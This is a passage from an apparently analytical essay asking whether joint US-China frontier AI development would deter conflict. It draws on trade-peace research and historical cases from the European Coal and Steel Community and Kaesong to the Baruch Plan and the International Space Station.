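This research suggests that dependence restrains a state only to the extent that it cannot replace what it would lose. A joint laboratory would do little to restrain China if Chinese companies could produce equally good models at home. It would do more if it had the only frontier model, as Goldstein and Salib want, but losing access would then be more alarming.

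The sizes of the statistical effects apply much less well to joint AI development. The studies measure trade as a share of the economy or of total trade, and even a $100 billion data centre would equal only about a third of one per cent of yearly American output, so it would hardly affect Oneal and Russett's measure. Its strategic value might be far greater than its cost, but none of the studies measures strategic value. They also mostly concern goods that do little to change the balance of power, whereas a frontier model could help one partner win a war with the other. When trade stops, a country has to replace its ordinary imports, but when joint research stops, it keeps whatever it learned.

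Trade is also spread over many firms, which makes it hard for governments to stop. Andrade's essay in China Focus describes how companies responded to pressure to leave China. Between 2017 and 2024, China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points, but total imports kept rising as firms bought more from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. Among Japanese multinationals in China, 81% took at least one step to reduce their risk between 2012 and 2022, but no more than 20% pulled out. Many expanded in other countries and left their Chinese operations unchanged.

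Andrade sees the small number of AI developers as an opportunity, because governments can reach them more easily with common safety rules. He estimates that about two dozen organisations in the two countries hold the frontier chips and models, compared with 50,000 exporters in the trade dispute of 2019. His argument works much better for his own proposals, which are limited to measures such as shared tests and a channel for reporting incidents, than for joint development. If two governments can set up a project by giving orders to a few laboratories, they can close it just as easily. Trade can survive years of political hostility partly because thousands of firms find ways to continue it.

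A state-run project would also have fewer domestic defenders than trade does. Trade supports jobs in many towns and profits in many industries, so ending it hurts people who can put pressure on politicians. A joint laboratory might employ a few thousand researchers, many of whom could easily find other work, perhaps at rival companies. Bostrom's plan for worldwide share ownership would keep more of this protection, and falling share prices during a dispute would give governments some of the costly signals that Gartzke describes.

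A government could still use the joint project to signal how seriously it took a dispute, for example by suspending its use of the shared chips for a month even though this would set back its own work. But trade allows thousands of small steps in industries with little military importance, while almost any interruption to a frontier AI project could leave the partner unsure whether it was a protest or the first stage of a withdrawal.

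## Historical cases of shared industry, energy and water

Statistical studies of trade average over thousands of pairs of states, but a joint AI project would be a single arrangement between two governments. Four of the best-known arrangements between rivals or recent enemies are the European Coal and Steel Community, the Kaesong Industrial Complex in North Korea, the pipelines that carried Soviet and then Russian gas to Europe, and the Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan. For each, it helps to ask what the two sides shared, who could seize it or cut it off, what happened in the first serious crisis, and what else might explain the outcome.

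### The European Coal and Steel Community

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and West Germany put all their coal and steel production under a common High Authority, which other European countries could join. Both industries were essential to making weapons. According to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *The Declaration of 9 May 1950*, the pool would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". France, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg signed a treaty in 1951, and the High Authority started work in 1952.

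The member states shared authority over the coal and steel market, while the mines and steelworks stayed with their existing owners. The members abolished tariffs and quotas on coal and steel among themselves, and the High Authority could tax production, lend money for investment, block mergers and fine firms that charged discriminatory prices. It could also require firms to report their investment plans in advance, which made it harder for a country to expand its steel industry for war without its neighbours noticing. In a severe slump it could set production quotas, but only if ministers from the member states agreed.

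Each government still had physical control of the plants on its own soil, and the High Authority had no police. West Germany could have ignored the treaty and given the Ruhr's steelworks its own orders. Schuman's claim that the pool would make war materially impossible was therefore too strong, though the pool did make preparations for war easier to see and more expensive.

The most serious dispute between France and West Germany in the early years of the European Coal and Steel Community concerned the Saar, a German-speaking coal region that France had separated from Germany after the war. In 1955 about two-thirds of the Saar's voters rejected a plan to give it a special European status, and France let the region join West Germany in 1957. The common market probably helped, because French steelworks could buy Saar coal whoever governed the region. But France also got mining rights there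 and the Moselle canal it wanted, and neither country was close to fighting.

The High Authority fared worse in its first economic crisis. Cheap oil and American coal left European mines with large unsold stocks in 1958, and in 1959 the High Authority asked the member governments for power to limit production. They refused, and mostly dealt with their mines individually. The community survived, but its members had taken back control of the industry they had pooled.

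Historians have other explanations for the long peace between France and Germany. In 1950 West Germany had no army, Allied troops were stationed on its territory, and an international authority already allocated the Ruhr's coal and steel. The Allied High Commission still supervised West Germany for the occupying powers, and two weeks after Schuman's announcement Jean Monnet, the French official behind the plan, addressed the commission to explain the High Authority's powers (CVCE, *The Schuman Declaration*). The United States had also promised to defend Western Europe, so France had protection against a German revival with or without the coal and steel pool.

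Alan Milward argued in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984) that France pursued the European Coal and Steel Community mainly out of national interest. France needed German coal and coke for its steelworks, and it turned to a shared market after failing to persuade the Americans and British to detach the Ruhr from Germany. Milward thought the community settled an old and dangerous dispute, but that the settlement depended on American power and Germany's defeat.

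An earlier experiment supports this objection. In 1926, French and German steelmakers agreed on production quotas, with fines for any country that exceeded them. Their cartel broke down in the Depression, revived in 1933, and was still operating when war began in 1939. It was private and much weaker than the High Authority, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the biggest differences between 1926 and 1951 were probably the occupation of Germany and the American troops, and the United States and China have no stronger ally with comparable power over both of them.

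### The Kaesong Industrial Complex

Kaesong is a closer parallel because the two Koreas were still preparing to fight each other. The complex opened in December 2004 in North Korea, just across the demilitarised zone. The North supplied land and labour, and the South capital, technology, materials and even the electricity (International Crisis Group, *The Case for Kaesong*, 2019). Its South Korean backers knew that relations would sometimes be bad and seem to have assumed that the complex would keep running anyway.

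Either side could stop production in a day. The South could cut off the power and recall its managers, and the North could keep its workers at home. But only the North could seize much, because all the factories were on its territory.

Manyin (2016), in *The Shutdown of the Joint North/South Korean Kaesong Industrial Complex*, gives figures from the South Korean government:

| Year | South Korean firms | North Korean workers | Value of output |
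|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 11 | 6,000 | $15 million |
| 2008 | 93 | 39,000 | $250 million |
| 2010 | 121 | 47,000 | $323 million |
| 2012 | 123 | 53,400 | $470 million |
| 2013 | 123 | 52,329 | $224 million |
| 2015 (January–October) | 124 | 54,357 | $470 million |

The North depended on the complex far more than the South did. It received over $500 million, including about $120 million in 2015, and the complex may have produced 20–30% of its exports. The South Korean firms there paid wages in dollars to the North Korean government, which probably passed on only a fraction to the workers. International Crisis Group calculates that the firms' profits grew by an average of 11% a year between 2007 and 2014, while other South Korean firms in the same industries declined. But even in the complex's best years, their revenue from it was only a fraction of 1% of South Korea's GDP.

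There is little sign that Kaesong worked as a hostage to restrain North Korea, although the North had the most to lose from its closure. The North tested nuclear weapons four times while the complex was open, and in 2010 it sank a South Korean naval vessel and shelled a South Korean island. After the sinking, the South cut off every economic tie except Kaesong. Manyin notes that some South Koreans still thought the complex had a restraining effect. The North might have behaved even worse without it.

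The North was also the first to shut the complex. On 8 April 2013, two months after its third nuclear test, a senior official visited the site and announced that the North would withdraw its workers. According to International Crisis Group, they did not turn up the next morning. The closure lasted five months, and output for the year fell by more than half. North Korea complained about American and South Korean military exercises, but its real motive is unclear. It may have had few other ways to show its anger at new United Nations sanctions. If so, closing Kaesong let it send a costly signal short of violence, much as Gartzke's theory of economic ties predicts.

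South Korea closed the complex on 10 February 2016, after North Korea's fourth nuclear test and a satellite launch. President Park Geun-hye's government said the North had spent the revenue on nuclear weapons and missiles. In 2017, a panel that reviewed the decision under her successor found no firm evidence of this, though money is hard to trace once a government has it. The North responded to the closure by expelling the remaining South Koreans, freezing the assets and putting the site under military control. It also cut two military hotlines, which removed some of the means of managing the crisis.

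The firms that owned the factories at Kaesong had no say in the decision to close the complex. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Press Conference Marks 10 Years Since Kaesong Shutdown*, one factory owner said he had heard the news only three hours before the closure became irrevocable. The firms now put their losses at about 1.3 trillion won. The government recognises 708.7 billion and has paid 578.7 billion, which the firms must return if the complex reopens. Of the 124 firms, 40 have suspended operations or closed. Private owners of chips in a shared data centre could be in the same position, with a great deal to lose and little influence over the governments that the project is meant to restrain.

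North Korea now seems to be using the factories that South Korean companies left behind. CSIS, an American think tank, cites press reports from 2017 that some of them were running secretly. VOA's *North Korea shows signs of using former joint industrial complex* counted 11 buses at the factories in satellite images from 28 September 2026, and found a new building on one company's site. In 2020 the North blew up the office in Kaesong where the two governments used to meet, and in 2024 it blew up the road and rail links across the border. In September 2026 a Seoul court ordered it to pay about $32 million for the office, though the South has no obvious way to collect. *North Korea ordered to pay $32 million for destroying inter-Korean office* (Kim, 2026) reports that this was the first time the South Korean government had directly sued the North.

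Kaesong arguably never got a fair trial. It was meant to grow to many hundreds of firms, and later to include multinational technology companies, which would have given both countries more to lose. After the North's first nuclear test in 2006, South Korea froze and later abandoned its plans to extend the site, though firms kept moving into the part already under development. Relations deteriorated after a conservative president sceptical of the North took office in 2008, for reasons that had little to do with the factories. *Seoul laments ‘self-inflicted’ closure of joint industrial park with North Korea* (Kim, 2026) reports that the Unification Ministry called the closure "self-inflicted" in February 2026. But a project like this has to survive while it is still too small to restrain anyone, and Kaesong never got past the first of its three planned stages.

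### Soviet and Russian gas

West Germany began receiving Soviet gas in 1973 under a deal in which German banks lent the Soviet Union money to buy German steel pipes. By the early 1980s, Western European banks and companies were helping to build a much larger pipeline from Siberia. The Soviet Union controlled the gas fields and could close the valves, while the Europeans controlled the loans, much of the equipment and the market.

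The pipeline's first crisis set the United States against its allies. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to European companies that made turbines to American designs. His officials argued that the gas would give Moscow leverage over Western Europe and hard currency to spend on weapons. The Europeans replied that they needed an alternative to Middle Eastern oil, and that Soviet gas would supply only about 5% of West Germany's energy. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany backed their companies, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

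For a long time the Europeans seemed to have been right. Soviet gas kept flowing in 1983, when West Germany accepted new American nuclear missiles despite fierce Soviet objections, and it kept flowing as the Soviet Union collapsed. But the gas trade did not stop West Germany from accepting the missiles, or the Soviet Union from building its own. Both sides wanted the trade to continue, and nuclear deterrence gave them a much stronger reason than trade did to avoid war.

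The Nord Stream pipeline, which opened in 2011, carried gas from Russia to Germany under the Baltic Sea. Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, owned 51% of it, and German, Dutch and French companies owned the rest. The commercial argument was that it avoided Ukraine, where disputes over prices and transit had interrupted supplies in 2006 and 2009. German politicians also hoped that close economic ties would make Russia a more reliable partner. In 2021 President Frank-Walter Steinmeier described energy as almost the last bridge between Russia and Europe.

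Polish and Ukrainian critics thought the first Nord Stream pipeline would make Ukraine less safe. Russia needed Ukraine's pipelines to reach its best customers, and a route around Ukraine weakened one of its reasons not to attack. In 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea, European companies agreed to help build a second line, Nord Stream 2.

In the autumn of 2021, Gazprom met its long-term contracts but sold little extra gas, and it let its storage sites in Germany run low. In January 2022, Fatih Birol, the head of the International Energy Agency, accused Russia of holding back supplies. Russia may have been preparing for war, or it may just have wanted Germany to approve the Nord Stream 2 pipeline. Germany suspended the approval process on 22 February, and Russia invaded Ukraine two days later.

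Russia then reduced supplies in stages. In April it cut off Poland and Bulgaria, which had refused to pay in roubles. It cut Nord Stream flows to 40% of capacity in June and 20% in July, and stopped them by early September, each time giving technical reasons that the German government considered a pretext. Later that month explosions wrecked three of the four Nord Stream pipes. Germany also took over Gazprom's German subsidiary and its storage sites, and Russia seized control of a power company mostly owned by Germany's Uniper.

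The fall in gas trade between Russia and the EU was expensive for both. The wholesale price of gas in Europe, usually around €20 per megawatt-hour before 2021, briefly passed €300 in August 2022. EU governments set aside more than €600 billion to protect households and businesses, according to Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels. Russia did well at first because prices rose faster than its exports fell. But its pipeline exports to the EU dropped from about 140 billion cubic metres in 2021 to under 30 billion in 2023, when Gazprom had its first annual loss in more than 20 years. President Putin presumably expected to lose some of this trade, and either thought that Europe would give in or cared more about Ukraine.

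Europe's dependence on Russian gas limited its sanctions after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The EU banned Russian coal and most Russian oil but not gas, largely because Germany and several other members feared for their industries. Dependence that was supposed to help prevent war therefore protected part of Russia's income while it fought. A state that relied heavily on shared compute might similarly hesitate to punish a partner's violation.

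Russian gas crossed Ukraine until the end of 2024, despite almost three years of war between the two countries. Russia wanted the sales, while Ukraine wanted the transit fees and the goodwill of European customers. The pipeline did not visibly moderate the war.

### The Indus Waters Treaty

India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty in 1960, after nine years of World Bank-sponsored negotiations. They divided the rivers instead of managing them together. India got the three eastern rivers, the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej, and Pakistan got most of the use of the three western ones, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, which carry roughly 80% of the water, according to Outlook India's *India-Pakistan Water Row*. A joint commission exchanged data and handled complaints.

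India is upstream of Pakistan, so only India could cut off the water. The Indus Waters Treaty allows India to build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers, but limits how much water they can store and where their gates and outlets can go, so that India could not easily hold back or release large amounts of water. This resembles Schelling's padlocks on a shared vault, since the limits reduce what India could gain by breaking its promise.

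The Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan survived the wars of 1965 and 1971 and the fighting at Kargil in 1999, though it prevented none of them. India kept paying towards Pakistan's new canals during the 1965 war. India would have gained little by leaving the treaty because it had no dams or canals that could divert much of the western rivers. Leaving would also have angered the World Bank and set an awkward example for China, which is upstream of India on the Brahmaputra. After militants attacked Indian forces in 2016 and 2019, Indian leaders threatened to use the water against Pakistan but kept the treaty.

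On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. The next day India put the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance". *The river in between* (Khan, 2026) quotes the decision, which demanded that Pakistan first "credibly and irrevocably" end its support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denied involvement in the attack. The suspension came in addition to military action. The two countries fought in early May until a ceasefire on 10 May, and the treaty remained suspended afterwards.

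A Court of Arbitration in The Hague ruled unanimously on 31 August 2026 that the Indus Waters Treaty remained in force. The treaty has no clause that lets one country suspend it alone, according to ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026). The judges also found that even if Pakistan had sponsored terrorism, it would not have materially breached the treaty, which concerns only the use of the rivers. They told India not to pour concrete for key parts of the Ratle dam until 90 days after a neutral expert rules on its design. The expert should rule by July 2027.

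India rejects the court's authority, partly because the World Bank appointed both a court and a neutral expert for the same dispute. Ranjan points out in *India and Pakistan’s water treaty was active for more than six decades* that the court cannot make India comply. If a joint AI project let states leave only over breaches within the project, that rule would be just as hard to enforce. A government that had just suffered an attack, or was in a confrontation over Taiwan, would be unlikely to stay in the project just because its partner had followed the rules on chips.

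So far the suspension has changed the flow of the rivers less than the rhetoric suggests. India has flushed silt from its reservoirs without Pakistan's agreement and revived a project on the Jhelum that it had shelved in 1987. But storing or diverting a large share of the water would take years of construction, according to Outlook India. The past limits on what India could build have therefore continued to protect Pakistan even after India stopped accepting them. That protection won't last forever, since Ranjan reports that India has sped up work on several dams.

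Information sharing stopped much sooner. Nhân Dân's *Pakistan đề nghị Ấn Độ thảo luận về Hiệp ước nước sông Ấn* reports Pakistan's complaint that India no longer shares data on the rivers. India also stopped volunteering updates on its construction schedule. The suspension has made the rivers a possible cause of war. CNA's *Tribunal says India cannot withdraw from water treaty with Pakistan* reports that India's water minister has said "not a single drop" will reach Pakistan, and that Pakistan has said it would treat any attempt to change the flow as an act of war.

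India's foreign ministry said on 20 November 2026 that there was "absolutely no change" in its position on the Indus Waters Treaty (Bishnu J, 2026, *India says no change in Indus Waters Treaty position*). Two days later, a Pakistani minister visiting Delhi offered to discuss the treaty if India formally invited him. The former Indian diplomat Ajay Bisaria told DW that India would not revive the treaty in its present form.

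### Did sharing change a decision?

None of the four arrangements clearly stopped a government from starting a confrontation it wanted. The best candidate is the Coal and Steel Community, which may have made it easier for France to give up the Saar, though France and West Germany already relied on the same protector. Otherwise, the arrangements mostly lasted as long as both sides wanted them to, sometimes through a war.

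Sharing had a clearer effect on how governments responded to provocations. South Korea spared Kaesong in 2010, India kept the Indus treaty in 2016 and 2019, and the EU did not ban Russian gas in 2022. In each case, a government that blamed the other side for an attack withheld a penalty because it would have hurt that government too or done it little good. This restraint may have kept some crises smaller, but it weakens deterrence, because a state that expects its partner to protect the shared asset has less reason to fear losing it.

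These examples are not a representative sample, so they could mislead in either direction. Writers remember the Coal and Steel Community because it grew into the European Union, and Nord Stream because it ended in a war. They rarely mention projects that ran quietly for decades or closed with little notice. Governments also choose when to share. France and West Germany did so after Germany's defeat in the Second World War, and the Koreas agreed on Kaesong soon after their leaders' first summit, so the goodwill that made these projects possible may also explain some of the good behaviour that followed. But the examples may also understate the benefits of sharing, because if a shared asset deters a government from starting a crisis, historians may have no crisis to study.

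The less famous case of the Enguri hydroelectric plant shows how much the choice of examples matters. Its dam is in territory that Georgia controls and its generators are in Abkhazia, which broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s, so neither side can produce the plant's electricity without the other. They have divided its output since the 1990s under an informal arrangement that survived the war of 2008. If Enguri were as well known as Nord Stream, advocates of joint AI development would probably cite it to show that rivals can keep a project going when each holds an essential part. Enguri did not prevent the war either, but one more example can't establish how often such projects prevent wars. A fair test would start from a list of projects that rivals proposed, including the ones they rejected, and compare those rivals' later conduct with that of similar rivals who shared nothing.

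## Historical cases of shared science and weapons technology

Cases of shared science and weapons technology are closer to a joint AI laboratory than partnerships over coal or gas are, because people take their knowledge with them when a partnership ends, while mines and pipelines stay in place. The Soviet Union twice helped build up a military power that later became its enemy, and in 1946 it rejected an American plan to put the most dangerous nuclear work under international ownership. Rivals have also kept joint projects going for decades, but most of these had little military value.

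### The German schools at Kama and Lipetsk

The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks or an air force after the First World War. The Soviet Union, which was also on poor terms with the victors, let the German army train in secret on its territory. German pilots trained at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, from the mid-1920s, and German tank officers trained at Kama, near Kazan, from 1929. Germany sent instructors, aircraft and prototype tanks, which it described as tractors. The Soviet Union provided the land, sent officers to some courses and was able to examine the aircraft and tanks.

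Both schools closed in 1933, after Hitler came to power. Germany could soon rearm at home and no longer needed to hide the work abroad. It invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

The schools probably made only a modest difference to German strength. Lipetsk trained about 120 fighter pilots and Kama a few dozen German tank officers, while Hitler's forces needed many thousands of each. Germany would have rearmed without the schools, though perhaps more slowly, because some graduates later trained others. The Soviet army also learned from the Germans, and it bought tank designs from Britain and the United States. The schools gave neither government a reason to avoid war with the other, because each kept what it had learned and had no remaining benefit to lose.

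Personal contacts didn't help much either. In 1937 Stalin's police treated Soviet officers' dealings with the German army as evidence of treason, even though this cooperation had been official policy. Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky was among the officers they shot. Researchers in a joint AI laboratory could face similar suspicion if relations broke down, which would make them less useful as a channel between the two governments.

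### Soviet nuclear aid to China

The Soviet Union gave China much more than it had given Germany. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) argues from Chinese and Russian archives that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave this help largely to strengthen his own position. In 1954, during the power struggle after Stalin's death, he wanted Mao Zedong's support and agreed to help China with peaceful nuclear research. Mao backed him again in June 1957, when he defeated an attempt to remove him from power. That October the Soviet Union agreed to help China build nuclear weapons, promising equipment for enriching uranium, sample missiles, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints.

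The early aid served both civilian and military purposes. Soviet engineers built a research reactor and a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) near Beijing and trained Chinese physicists to use them. Mao had intended from the start to base a weapons programme on this help. The former head of China's main nuclear physics institute told Shen in an interview that its number of specialists grew from about 60 to 6,000 in two and a half years.

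Moscow tried to stay ahead by limiting what its experts could teach. Each could lecture only on the part of the 1951 Soviet bomb he had been responsible for. The R-2 missiles China received were already obsolete in the Soviet Union. A Soviet general training Chinese missile crews had to ask Moscow over a special embassy line whenever he was unsure what he could discuss. Some advisers had no instructions and were so afraid of punishment that they said only what the Chinese could have read in newspapers.

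The crisis came in August 1958, when China began shelling Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting its Soviet ally. Khrushchev feared that Mao would drag the Soviet Union into a war with the United States. China was then slow to give the Soviets an unexploded American Sidewinder missile that had landed on its territory, and when it did, a key part of the guidance system was missing.

By one Russian account, the model bomb had sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for months while Soviet officials found reasons not to send it. They asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom, then said it was not secure enough. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote to suspend delivery, saying that news of the transfer could wreck the Geneva talks on banning nuclear tests (*Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee*, 1959, Wilson Center Digital Archive). It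 suggested that China spend the next two years producing bomb material and promised that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect the whole socialist camp. Shen and Xia put more weight on the Taiwan crisis, since Khrushchev had promised a rapid delivery only four months before it.

China named its bomb project "596" after the month of the letter and planned to finish in eight years. By 23 August 1960, the last Soviet nuclear experts had left, taking important blueprints with them. Of 30 industrial projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help build, nine were complete and another nine had to shut down for lack of equipment. China still tested a bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over five years after the letter. Less than five years later, Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack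 on China's nuclear sites.

In the terms used earlier for hostages, the model bomb was future access, which the Soviet Union could still withhold. The prospect of receiving it seems to have restrained China very little, since China shelled Jinmen while expecting the model soon. A secretary at the Soviet embassy later called the decision to withhold the model a blunder because it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left Moscow without leverage. Ending aid earlier might have delayed China much longer, since Shen and Xia think China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six agreements on Soviet aid.

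The United States had also unintentionally helped China's missile program. Qian Xuesen, whom China put in charge of missile research in 1956, had trained and worked in California. American officials took away his security clearance in 1950, held him in the country for five years and then let him leave for China. A government that ends a joint AI project would face the same choice about whether to let its partner's researchers go home with what they know.

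### International ownership of nuclear work

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and wanted to prevent an arms race. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up a plan for the State Department, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They concluded that inspection alone could not work. If countries could mine uranium and run reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to judge what each country intended to do with the material they produced, and every country would be tempted to cheat.

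*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, own all uranium mines and run all plants that could produce material for bombs. Any such mine or plant owned by anyone else would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would not need to judge intentions. Countries could still do most research and run safer kinds of power plant under licence. The authority would also do research, even on explosives, because an agency that only policed others would soon know too little to recognise a new danger. Goldstein and Salib want their proposed joint AI laboratory to lead the world for a related reason, so that each member can be sure it is not behind.

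In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Oppenheimer's group recommended spreading nuclear plants and stockpiles among countries. They expected that a country might one day seize the plants on its soil, and the international authority running them would have at most a token guard. If that happened, the other countries would have similar plants within their own borders. The group estimated that the country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war, which would give everyone else time to respond.

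The year's warning that the plan would give other countries is the part that transfers worst to AI. A country that seized a uranium plant would still have to make the bombs, but a seized data centre may contain a finished model, and a host that could get past the locks might have it running the same day. Spreading data centres among countries would still stop one country from getting everything.

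The consultants also relied on "denaturing", a treatment they believed would make nuclear material useless for bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this is not technically possible. The encryption and kill switches in current proposals for joint AI projects are similarly unproven, and a government would take a large risk by giving up its own project because of them.

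### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan at the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch changed the plan to leave more mining and refining to private companies. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto it. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block any penalty, including one against itself. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

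Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a ban on atomic weapons that would leave the plants in national hands.

| | Oppenheimer's group | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | International authority owns and runs them | International authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| American bombs | The United States hands them over in phases | The United States gives them up once controls are working | All states destroy their bombs within three months |
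| Violations | Other states see the warning and defend themselves | Punishment without a veto | Each state's own laws apply, and the veto remains |

The order of concessions probably mattered more than the veto, though the veto got most of the attention. As Zaidi and Dafoe note, critics at the time pointed out that war would be the only real penalty if a great power broke the agreement, and that other countries could go to war with or without a vote. Baruch wanted a survey of uranium supplies early on, while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan. Gromyko's version reversed the problem, since the United States would disarm before anyone could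 check what the Soviet Union was building.

The commission considering the plan approved it at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union then blocked it with its veto in the Security Council.

In August 1945 Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and historians doubt that any version of international control would have persuaded him to stop. Cables discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, agreed in November 1946 to call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. They did so after the Americans had attacked their proposals for not covering control. They gave up very little, because they could expect to use the veto there. Gromyko said forty years later he was certain that Stalin would never have given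 up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

Inspection was itself a serious problem. Zaidi and Dafoe think any monitoring intrusive enough to reassure the United States would have looked like a mortal threat to the Soviet government, which was weaker and much more secretive.

American officials were also reluctant to give up their advantage. According to OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Department of Energy history of the Manhattan Project, they feared Soviet troops in Europe while their own army was shrinking. Many also expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for a long time. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart. But two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four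 years after Hiroshima, using a design its spies had copied from the Americans.

The Baruch Plan failed, and the United States lost its nuclear monopoly without getting anything in return. If American officials overestimate their lead over China in AI, as they did their lead over the Soviet Union, they will undervalue a joint project. The plan's failure does not show whether international ownership would have restrained the United States and the Soviet Union, but it does suggest that negotiations can fail over who should go first, even when both governments say they accept the aim.

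### Apollo-Soyuz and the Space Station

At a summit in Moscow in May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two arms control agreements and also agreed to dock their spacecraft in orbit. An American Apollo and a Soviet Soyuz docked on 17 July 1975 and stayed joined for about two days. The engineers had designed a docking mechanism with two matching halves, so that either craft could take the active role, and an airlock between the two cabins, which had different air at different pressures. They shared details of the docking system but not of their rockets, which were closely related to missiles.

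Plans for further joint flights lapsed as relations got worse. The Reagan administration let the space agreement expire in 1982 because of the crackdown in Poland. However, American shuttles used a later version of the docking mechanism when they visited the Russian station Mir in the 1990s. The two commanders, Thomas Stafford and Alexei Leonov, stayed friends until Leonov died in 2019, though their friendship had no visible effect on either government.

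The United States invited Russia to join the International Space Station in 1993, partly to save money and partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries such as Iran. Crews have lived on the station since November 2000. Russian engines keep it from falling out of orbit, while American gyroscopes normally hold it steady and American solar panels supply some of the Russian section's electricity. Either country could leave the partnership, but it could not easily run its own section without the other's equipment.

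The United States and Russia became less equally dependent on each other when the United States retired its space shuttle in 2011. For almost nine years, American astronauts could reach the International Space Station only on Russian rockets, and the price of a seat eventually reached about $90 million. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, NASA suspended most contacts with Russia but exempted the station. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister under American sanctions, suggested that the United States send its astronauts up by trampoline. Both countries stayed in the program, but the United States paid SpaceX and Boeing to develop their own crew capsules, and SpaceX flew astronauts to the station in 2020.

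After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, hinted that the International Space Station might fall out of orbit without Russian help. A month later, an American astronaut returned on schedule in a Russian capsule. In July, NASA and the Russian agency agreed to keep carrying each other's crews, so that each side would have someone aboard if one country's rockets were out of service. Later that month Russia said it would leave the station after 2024, but in 2023 it agreed to stay until 2028. American cargo craft have practised raising the station's orbit, so the United States now depends less on Russia.

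The International Space Station kept working, but there is little evidence that it made Russia behave better. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test in November 2021, and the debris forced all seven people on the station, including two Russians, to shelter in their capsules. The station also sometimes made Russia harder to punish. A 2000 law barred NASA from paying Russia for the station unless the president certified that Russia was not helping Iran acquire missiles and other weapons. Congress made an exception in 2005 because NASA would need seats on Russian spacecraft.

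### Uranium, mutual inspection and open research

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. Russia diluted it into fuel for power stations and shipped it to America until 2013. The uranium was enough for about 20,000 warheads, and for much of that time the fuel produced about a tenth of American electricity. Russia earned roughly $17 billion. Americans monitored the dilution at Russian plants, and Russians could check how the United States used the fuel.

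The deal survived arguments about money, NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999 and Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. It helped that the United States paid as the fuel arrived, so neither side had to trust the other with more than a small part of the total, much as Schelling recommends for large exchanges. Russia would also have had to enrich the diluted uranium again to use it in weapons. But Russia was short of money and had far more warheads than it needed, so it could spare the uranium, whereas neither the United States nor China has a surplus of advanced chips.

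Argentina and Brazil each built plants to enrich uranium outside international inspection, and each worried about the other. They settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, while generals still ruled both countries. After civilian government returned, Argentina's president showed Brazil's president a secret Argentine enrichment plant in 1987, and Brazil showed Argentina one of its own the following year. In 1991 they set up ABACC, a joint agency that still sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The inspectors count nuclear material and do not need to learn how the other country's centrifuges work, so the agency makes cheating harder without giving either country the other's technology.

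The United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, in 1972 to do research together. It had an American director and a Soviet council chairman, and it still studies problems such as energy and the environment. *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, published in The National Interest, proposes a joint institute for AI safety on the same model. It argues that spying never became a major problem at IIASA because the institute's research was not secret, and that most AI safety research is public too.

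The Reagan administration stopped paying for American membership in the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in 1982, partly because it worried about technology leaking to the Soviet Union, and a private academy had to raise the money instead. The threat of losing membership was also weak, because a government that left could still read IIASA's papers. An AI institute that also published its research openly might therefore build some familiarity between the two countries' researchers but would do very little to deter either government from cheating.

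### CERN and NASA's work with China

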